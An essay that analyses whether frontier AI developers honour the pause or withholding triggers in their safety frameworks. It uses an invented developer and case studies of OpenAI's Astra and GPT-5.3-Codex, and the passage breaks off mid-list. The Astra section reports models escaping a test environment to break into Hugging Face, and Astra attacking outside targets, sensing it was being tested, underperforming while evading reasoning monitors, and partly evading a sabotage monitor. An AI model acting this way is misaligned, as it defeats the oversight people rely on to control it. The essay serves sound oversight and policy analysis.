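# What would count as a frontier AI developer honouring a pause or withholding trigger

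## What a pause or withholding trigger asks of a developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. California's 2025 law SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply to developers that also have yearly revenue above $500 million.

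Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must act, often by adding safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. These include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run the model).

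Some frameworks contain triggers, which require a developer to pause or withhold when a condition is met, usually a capability threshold. A developer pauses when it stops some or all of a model's training, testing or internal use, which means use by its own staff and systems while the public has no access. It withholds when it keeps a finished or nearly finished model from some or all users. Compliance is hard to judge when a developer neither stops completely nor ignores its own rule, and judging those cases starts with working out exactly what the rule requires.

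### Where the idea came from

The usual starting point is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle with its current protections, and under what conditions going further would be too dangerous. Its main example was biological weapons. A developer that could not stop users from getting a model's help with such a weapon would have to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. A developer that could not protect the model's weights from theft would have to avoid building more models with that ability until its security improved.

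METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who expected catastrophe soon and to people who thought the worry premature, because development would halt if tests confirmed the danger and continue if they found nothing.

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company highlighted its promise to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In December, OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated risk from "low" to "critical". OpenAI could release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop further only those at "high" or below.

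The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of these commitments. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. The main promise is to have safeguards ready, and delay is the fallback. A developer whose safeguards are ready in time never has to pause, so the absence of a pause does not by itself show that it broke its commitment.

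In May 2024 the idea became an international, though still voluntary, commitment. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below those thresholds.

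That is about as strong as the language of this field gets, but the signatories kept considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds and assesses the risk that remains after mitigation. Approaches "may evolve", provided the company publishes its reasons. However, under the commitments it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, and outside judges can use that provision.

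By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. The wording varied a lot in strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None scored above 50% for its policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, and most used phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as a pause.

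### The five pieces of a trigger

Take an invented developer, Northmoor, with this rule in its safety framework:

*If the Safety Committee determines that a model can guide a science graduate through making a known biological weapon, Northmoor will not release the model outside the company, and will stop training more capable models, until an outside team has spent four weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards and failed. The board may amend this rule if it first publishes the amendment and its reasons.*

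The rule has five parts: a condition (what the model can do), a determination (the committee's formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold), a required action with a certain scope, a release condition (what must be true before the pause or withholding may end), and a power to amend. Northmoor can obey, bend or break each part. It bends a part when it weakens the rule in a way it could defend by citing the rule's wording.

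| Piece | Obeyed | Bent | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Northmoor tests the model at full strength, with its refusals switched off | It tests with little effort to draw out the model's best performance | It invents the test results |
| Determination | The committee reviews the results and records a decision | The committee puts off its decision until after the launch | The committee finds the threshold reached, and the chief executive treats the finding as void |
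| Action and scope | No outsider gets the model, and training of stronger models stops | Northmoor goes on training a stronger model and calls it "equally capable" | It sells access to the public |
| Release condition | The outside team works for four weeks and fails, and then Northmoor releases | The team gets four weeks but only a few hours of access a day | Northmoor releases in the second week |
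| Power to amend | The board publishes a change with its reasons before relying on it | The board publishes a looser threshold the day before the committee meets | The board changes the rule in secret |

Real frameworks differ on every one of these pieces, and the differences decide cases.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* objected that the condition in Anthropic's 2023 policy was whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, a phrase that reasonable people will interpret differently. Less obviously, conditions differ in whether they measure the model's raw ability or the risk left over once safeguards are on. OpenAI's 2023 limits used the risk left over, as does Meta's rule for stopping development, which applies only where the developer cannot mitigate the risk. A good enough safeguard keeps such a condition from being met. Safeguards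 have no such effect under a rule about raw ability, like Northmoor's, where their quality matters only for the release condition.

Most tests set tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones, as the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by setting an alert threshold, a test result below the capability threshold that warns them the model may be close to it. Frameworks differ on whether a developer must stop when a model crosses the alert threshold or only examine the model more closely.

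Developers almost always decide for themselves whether a trigger has been met. In the frameworks that METR compared, the final decision on release lies with the chief executive or a delegate at OpenAI, the chief scientist at Cohere, and senior leadership at Amazon. A model can therefore have a dangerous ability before anyone formally decides that it does. Northmoor's rule begins "if the Safety Committee determines", so it does not cover a dangerous model on which the committee has never ruled, whereas a rule that began "if a model can" would.

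The scope of G42's response depends on which protection fails. The Abu Dhabi technology company must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot secure the weights. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment when it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Drafters most easily leave out internal use. Northmoor's rule, for example, leaves its staff free to keep running the dangerous model. METR's original sketch covered internal use, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists a model's development, its placing on the market and its use separately.

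Release conditions tend to be the vaguest part. Amazon will hold a model back until it has "identified and implemented" appropriate additional safeguards, which at least requires the safeguards to exist. OpenAI's rule for its "Critical" level calls for a halt until it has "specified" adequate safeguards. Microsoft's pause lasts until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk", but Microsoft states no test for when they have. Google DeepMind may accept its security as adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities, so a rival's standard can help satisfy the condition.

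The last element is the power to change or waive the rule. An amendment changes the rule from then on, while a waiver excuses one case and leaves the rule in force. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in December 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, the board approved them, and the new text had to be public before it took effect. SB 53 is looser about timing, giving a large developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, according to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm.

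The best-known ground for a waiver is that a rival is acting recklessly. In 2023, METR allowed a waiver on this ground if the developer had first exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, and then told its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's later version was less demanding. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, reasoning that its own addition to the risk would be small. Stelling and colleagues object that clauses like this tie safety to whatever the industry is doing.

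### Five responses short of a full stop

When a model nears or crosses a threshold, developers have tended to respond in one of five ways that fall between clear compliance and clear breach.

- Rereading a result: the developer keeps the test score but revises its view of what the score means, often with the help of further evidence, and determines that the model has not reached the threshold.
- Changing the threshold or the required safeguard: the developer amends its framework so that the same model, or the same protections, now pass.
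- Releasing with added safeguards: the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold and releases it with measures meant to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
- Restricting release or keeping to internal use: the developer gives the model only to chosen outsiders, or only to its own staff and systems.
- Pausing in part: the developer stops some training, testing or internal use and carries on with the rest.

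All five can look like evasion from outside, and any of them can be evasion. But the purpose of most triggers is release with added safeguards. If Northmoor's outside team has worked its four weeks and failed, the rule provides for release. Some frameworks allow release even before the full safeguards are ready. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy let two named officers approve interim measures, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model in one subject, if these gave as much assurance as the full standard.

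A partial measure can also fully meet a developer's commitment. Northmoor must stop training more capable models, so it can keep training smaller ones and still comply fully. G42's rule calls for a restricted release, which would break Northmoor's rule because that rule bars all outsiders. Microsoft lists phased release to trusted users among its ordinary safeguards.

Rereading the evidence is harder to assess, because the developer is usually the only party that has seen all of it. A developer can have an honest reason to reread, such as a suspicion that the model memorised the answers to a test, in which case a high score overstates its ability. Google DeepMind's first framework said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold or adopt additional protocols, such as more precise evaluations. Under that wording,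 a second round of testing could be an authorised response. But more testing can also show that a model is more capable than it first appeared, since it may do better with different prompting or more tools, and a developer keen to launch has little reason to look for that.

Changing the rule deserves the most suspicion of the five, because it changes the standard by which others would judge the developer. It is still sometimes right. The early thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to revise their approaches. Outsiders need a record of each change and the reason for it. Without one, as Stelling and colleagues point out, they cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment.

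### Text, purpose and outcome

People who argue about whether a developer "honoured" its framework are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether the developer did what the words required, whether its conduct served the rule's purpose, or whether the outcome was safe. METR described that purpose in 2023 as keeping protective measures ahead of dangerous capabilities.

The text and the purpose can easily give different answers. If Northmoor gives its outside team four weeks but so little access that the team could never have succeeded, it has followed the text but defeated the purpose. If it lends the model, under tight control, to a government laboratory that wants to prepare defences against the weapon in question, it breaks the text, which bars any release outside the company, but arguably serves the purpose well. The Federation of American Scientists treats this gap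 between letter and spirit as a basic weakness of voluntary frameworks, because safeguards cost money and a developer benefits from reading loose wording loosely.

Outcomes are the worst of the three guides to whether a developer served the trigger's purpose. If a reckless release had a 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe, 99 times in 100 no catastrophe would follow, and the developer could point to its clean record. A careful developer can also be unlucky. Any judgement about purpose therefore has to depend on what the developer knew and did at the time.

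Anthropic's 2025 policy separated the questions by providing for a roughly yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that brief could find Northmoor's hobbled four-week test compliant. For large developers in California, following the text of their own frameworks is now also a legal duty under SB 53, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and wording like "may consider" may leave nothing definite to violate.

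## OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026: a partial pause, then release with safeguards

In August 2026 OpenAI warned that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI's written rule for that level was to halt development. The company stopped some work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model 27 days after the warning. This is the fullest test so far of a written halt rule, because OpenAI itself concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold and published a good deal about what it did next.

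### Three rules for a Critical model

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, was in force. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with a High and a Critical threshold. Roughly, a model reaches High if it makes an existing kind of severe harm much more likely, and Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. By severe harm, OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars.

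A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened, or well-defended, target when given only a broad goal. Three rules apply once a model reaches the threshold.

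- The halt rule: OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".
- The development rule: the model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks while it is still in development, even if OpenAI never means to release it.
- The release rule: OpenAI may not deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm from that deployment.

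The 2025 framework does not forbid the release of a Critical model. It drops the 2023 beta's "medium" ceiling and makes release depend on whether OpenAI judges the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed. It uses "holistic judgment" and doesn't have to follow any single score. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group, but the board can reverse it.

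### From warning to release

In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by immediately stopping frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

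OpenAI warned about Astra on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of tests, it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability. It announced stricter security requirements for work on its more capable models and paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet them. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* said the framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release.

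On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A "significant number" of Astra workloads also remained paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, Forlini reported for Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The same day OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

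The widely reported two-week pause is weak evidence about the halt rule. OpenAI published no start or end date for it. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face break-in and gives its purpose as hardening the training infrastructure, so some or all of the two weeks may have passed before anyone at OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical. However, according to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. The paused Astra workloads and the hold on the largest run are better evidence because both were in force after 7 August.

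OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after the warning. It disclosed the restart on 1 September, the same day it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In that announcement, OpenAI also declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The public therefore learned that Astra had crossed the threshold only after the biggest hold had ended, when release was near.

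The model went on general release on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI kept its strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with wider access to follow for vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted the cost of this choice, which OpenAI acknowledged: the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. (A further pause, from 20 September, followed a separate incident and not a threshold.)

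### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI set out its evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards that it published with the model. The figures below come from that report and compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated High. Irregular, a security company, ran the tests in the first two rows.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
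|---|---|---|
| Challenges on real software and hardware solved, out of 226 (Irregular) | 34 | 86 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once, out of 10 (Irregular) | 6 | 9 |
| Targets resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems broken into, out of 22 | 1 | 10 |
| Adversarial requests for hacking help refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Very hard tasks in which the model attacked an off-limits decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
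| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Instructions about its own reasoning that the model managed to follow | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate underperformance caught by a monitor that reads only the reasoning, after an instruction to evade it | nearly 100% | under 11% |

OpenAI's own experts supervised the tests that came closest to the wording of the threshold. They gave Astra a goal, source code, common research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, used one to gain privileges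 it should not have had.

The automated tests are less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and also found two unreported flaws.

In Irregular's tests, Astra broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results make it less clear that Astra met the threshold, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's account describes two such successes in detail. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger could have argued that two is not many and cited Irregular in support. OpenAI declared the threshold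 crossed anyway, which counts clearly in its favour because a developer has more control over that determination than over any other part of a trigger.

### The safeguards, and a monitor that catches less

OpenAI had two dangers to guard against: people using Astra to attack others, and Astra taking harmful actions nobody had asked for.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automated filters, and restricted the riskiest functions. Because of the restriction, Astra under ordinary access completed only 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Four private firms tried to defeat the safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. But OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with attacks, which the company then worked to block.

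The evidence about Astra's own conduct is harder to interpret. The table shows large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found misbehaviour in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often suspected that it was in a simulation, so nobody can be sure how it would act outside one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

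OpenAI also relied on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, listed the fall in Astra's "monitorability" among the seven points the company called most important. Astra writes down less of its reasoning and has far more control over what it writes. The UK institute found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems the institute rated at about 31 minutes half the time, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

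Most of the bad results, though, came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. A monitor with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and caught every attack on the decoy. OpenAI also found no signs that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. But in one test, researchers told Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, without telling it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote less, and the reasoning-only monitor missed some of the attacks.

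The decline matters for compliance as well as safety. If a High or Critical model was found able to undermine its safeguards, one response OpenAI listed in 2025 was to require a case for the safeguards that holds up despite that ability. For Astra, OpenAI argued that the model's good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. That argument is coherent, but it rests on the kind of behavioural tests that Apollo considered weak evidence. OpenAI added that it would not accept further decline beyond "a limit", which it did not specify, without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

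### Whether "cannot rule out" started the duty

OpenAI's halt rule is written in terms of what a model can do and does not mention a determination, so read literally it covers a Critical model even if nobody has determined that it is Critical. But the framework also has a procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company can hardly act on a fact it has not established.

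Two lighter duties begin sooner. OpenAI must start work on the matching safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and must apply extra safeguards during development when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. OpenAI started on both on 7 August, which was at least as early as it had promised, because "cannot rule out" is a weaker finding than "likely".

The halt is harder to date. If Astra's ability alone was enough to start it, it had probably started by early August, when tests first showed what the model could do. Some training continued through August, so the model of 1 September may have been somewhat stronger. If the halt required a determination, it began on an unpublished date no later than 1 September. OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient by then, so the halt could have lasted no time.

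The earlier date is the better reading. If a halt applied only after the company's final ruling, the company could make it meaningless by ruling late. OpenAI's conduct also fits the earlier date, because on 7 August it presented its restrictions as a consequence of the finding under the framework, without waiting for a firmer finding.

Press accounts misdated OpenAI's determination that Astra presented a Critical risk. Forlini reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already made it, but the company said that day only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI made the determination two weeks later.

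### What OpenAI had to have "specified"

To specify a safeguard ordinarily means to state in detail what it must be, before anyone builds it. The rest of the table containing the halt rule supports that sense. For High models, OpenAI wrote "require" safeguards that meet the High standard, so its drafters knew how to ask for working protections when they wanted them. The Critical entry for cybersecurity also has the word "standards" after "security controls", unlike the matching entries for biology and self-improvement. The grammar is clumsy and the extra word may be a slip, but it makes the paper reading more natural, because OpenAI would then have to specify a set of standards.

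On this reading, OpenAI could end the halt with a document. The development rule is stricter, because OpenAI can meet it only with safeguards that reduce the risk in practice. Since that rule already requires working safeguards, "specified" in the halt rule need not mean "working".

The halt rule is also circular, which matters more. OpenAI must specify standards that would meet "a Critical standard", but the framework contains no Critical standard. Its appendix describes security practices and example safeguards for High models only. OpenAI therefore had to define the Critical standard itself when it needed to meet it.

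By the release on 3 September, OpenAI had published parts of what such a standard might contain. By 18 August, it required the strictest level of isolation for work involving Astra and monitored all of the model's tool use. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI said the monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of that being monitored. On 1 September it added a section on safeguards "required for critical capabilities", organised around misuse and unauthorised action. OpenAI did not specify how well a measure must perform to count as meeting the Critical level, and it did not present any of these statements as the missing standard.

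The framework did not oblige OpenAI to publish one, and an internal Safeguards Report, which the system card summarises publicly, may contain it. But in 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected, though it did not promise, to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning, the company still described the update as future work. This is the clearest sign that Astra had its abilities before OpenAI had the rules for handling them.

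### Whether a partial pause is a halt

The halt rule does not specify what has to stop. "Further development" could mean developing only the Critical model, or also developing stronger models from it. It does not obviously mean every project in the company, so the problem is the continued work on Astra, and the product work that continued in August is no breach.

Some of that work is easy to defend. OpenAI had to keep testing Astra to learn whether it was Critical, and had to run it to test the safeguards. If "development" means making a model more capable, neither activity counts as development. But by OpenAI's own account, it also continued smaller-scale training, and some of the Astra work that met the new requirements was training.

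A better defence is that the full halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its standards. After that, the company may continue any work that meets them and must stop the rest, which is the distinction OpenAI drew on 7 August. On this account, the partial pause was what the rules required, because the full halt had already ended or had never needed to begin.

The weak point is the order of events. In its statement of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It did not say that it had finished defining them by 7 August, or that they were meant for a Critical model. If they were incomplete when the warning came, OpenAI should have stopped all training that made Astra more capable until they were complete, even if that took only a few days. It has published nothing to show that it did.

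A lawyer for OpenAI might also point out that the halt rule appears in a column headed "guidelines". That could matter in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But OpenAI wrote "halt" without any qualification, so the heading is a poor argument about good faith, and the company has not made that argument in its statements about Astra. Its statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not quote the halt rule. They use "paused", "slowed", "delayed" and "on hold", but give no date on which a halt began or ended. Forecasting contracts about a "pause" would have faced the same ambiguity.

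### The restart on 28 August

OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, but the order of the two dates matters less than it seems. If the halt began with the warning, it could end before any determination, provided that the standards were ready. If the halt required a determination, it had either not begun on 28 August or had begun in private. In either case, the restart was proper only if OpenAI had met its release condition by that day. OpenAI wrote that it restarted the run after putting the new safety and security requirements in place.

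OpenAI had held the run back because its purpose was to train future versions of Astra, which would presumably be more capable. The evidence it published on 1 and 3 September mostly concerns the finished Astra and its safeguards for customers. Outsiders know that OpenAI had tightened isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements for the restarted run, but they have almost no figures on how well those protections worked in training. The development rule applies to that run if the new versions are also Critical, as one would expect them to be.

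The four days do put outside judges at a disadvantage, because until 1 September nobody outside the company could have known that the hold was over or asked whether the condition for ending it had been met.

### Marginal risk and internal use

The framework has an escape clause on marginal risk that OpenAI could have tried to use. Under it, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

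OpenAI did not invoke this clause in the system card, and instead defended the release by arguing that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. However, the framework also directs the Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges any set of safeguards, and OpenAI does not have to announce that the group has done so. Rivals' models may therefore have influenced the decision even though OpenAI did not invoke the escape clause.

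On internal use OpenAI relied on the framework openly. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that Astra's abilities meant that safeguards were required "even for internal deployment". It encrypted saved copies of the model, tightened access to them, and monitored all use of Astra with tools. Astra models also had to pass an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use before most staff could have them as coding assistants. OpenAI paused work that did not comply. (Its separate rule on internal use of High models had already caused a dispute in February, over GPT-5.3-Codex.)

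These steps are the kind that the development rule requires, but it is less certain whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems while doing ordinary coding work, and to hide the sabotage. A specialised monitor with a full view of the model's reasoning and actions missed almost nothing, but Astra had "some success" against the system that OpenAI was using, where it avoided the top-priority alert that summons the security team.

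### The case for OpenAI and the case against

OpenAI's defence is that it slowed down when its protections fell short and resumed when they had caught up, and much of the record supports this. The company announced an unwelcome finding before it was certain, kept its largest training run on hold for at least ten days after its 18 August statement, and accepted a delay to a major product. It then declared the threshold crossed on evidence it could have disputed. The release followed the framework's procedure. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, the company's leadership made the decision, and OpenAI published a long account that included the fall in monitorability.

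Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave the best argument for why a short and partial pause can be enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that she called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing is about developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Both spoke in August, before the restart and the release. They were also judging whether the pause was sensible, which concerns the rule's purpose rather than its wording.

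Nobody Axios or Forlini quoted accused OpenAI of breaking the halt rule, and the closest thing to a challenge came from the reporters. Axios wrote that "neither is stopping", referring to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that nothing guaranteed either would take enough time. Freedman likewise expected the length and rigour of such pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Forlini wrote that outsiders would struggle to judge whether the new protections were adequate without a full account of the Hugging Face break-in.

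The case against counting this as an honoured pause has to rest mainly on the text. OpenAI promised to halt, but instead decided which work could continue and which could not. It has not shown a dated Critical standard, and the framework update it expected to make first was still unfinished when the warning came. OpenAI also made every decision about whether the conditions were satisfied, though it stood to gain from the answer.

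OpenAI followed its procedure on the release rule, though whether its safeguards are as good as it believes is disputed. It took serious steps on the development rule but published too little to show that they were sufficient. The objection is strongest on the halt rule. OpenAI complied with that rule if it had specified standards for a Critical model by 7 August, or if the duty applied only from the formal determination and the standards existed by then. The public record does not establish the first, and the second reading makes the rule nearly worthless. OpenAI's conduct is better described as bending the rule than breaking it. The date on which OpenAI adopted its requirements for a Critical model, and a log of the Astra training between 7 August and that date, could change that verdict in either direction.

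## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026: a dispute over what the rule said

Six months before Astra, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what a different rule in the same framework meant, though they largely agreed on what OpenAI had done.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for long programming tasks and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework lists safeguards for such models against misalignment, which means a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI did not claim to have those safeguards at the required standard. It argued that the rule required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

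### What OpenAI had and had not done

The evidence for the High rating was incomplete, but OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests. It completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate test by Irregular.

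OpenAI's staff were also using the model. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company argues that its protections reduce a risk enough.

The disputed clause applies to "large-scale internal deployment". In effect, OpenAI must not let its staff and systems use a High model widely until the safeguards are ready. The clause would not by itself have stopped the public release, for which the framework requires separate safeguards against misuse.

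### The complaint and the reply

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The group said this also broke California's SB 53, which makes the framework binding on OpenAI. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group also argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

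OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI had already set out this position before the complaint, in a note in the system card on the day of release, which said that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous.

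Several outside readers saw no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from The Midas Project's side, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also agreed.

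### Two readings of one table

The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. OpenAI filled in the row's three columns as follows for a High cybersecurity model.

| Column heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of important flaws |
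| Associated risk of severe harm | Many more attacks of existing kinds. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that can get past OpenAI's isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks |
| Risk-specific safeguard guidelines | High-standard security; High-standard safeguards against misuse for external deployment; "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment"; help for cyberdefence |

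The Midas Project's reading takes three steps:

1. OpenAI treats the model as having crossed the threshold in the first column.
2. The last column lists what OpenAI must then do, and the entry on misalignment has only one condition, large-scale internal deployment.
3. OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale, so it needs the safeguards.

OpenAI's reading adds a link through the middle column:

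1. OpenAI treats the model as having crossed the threshold.
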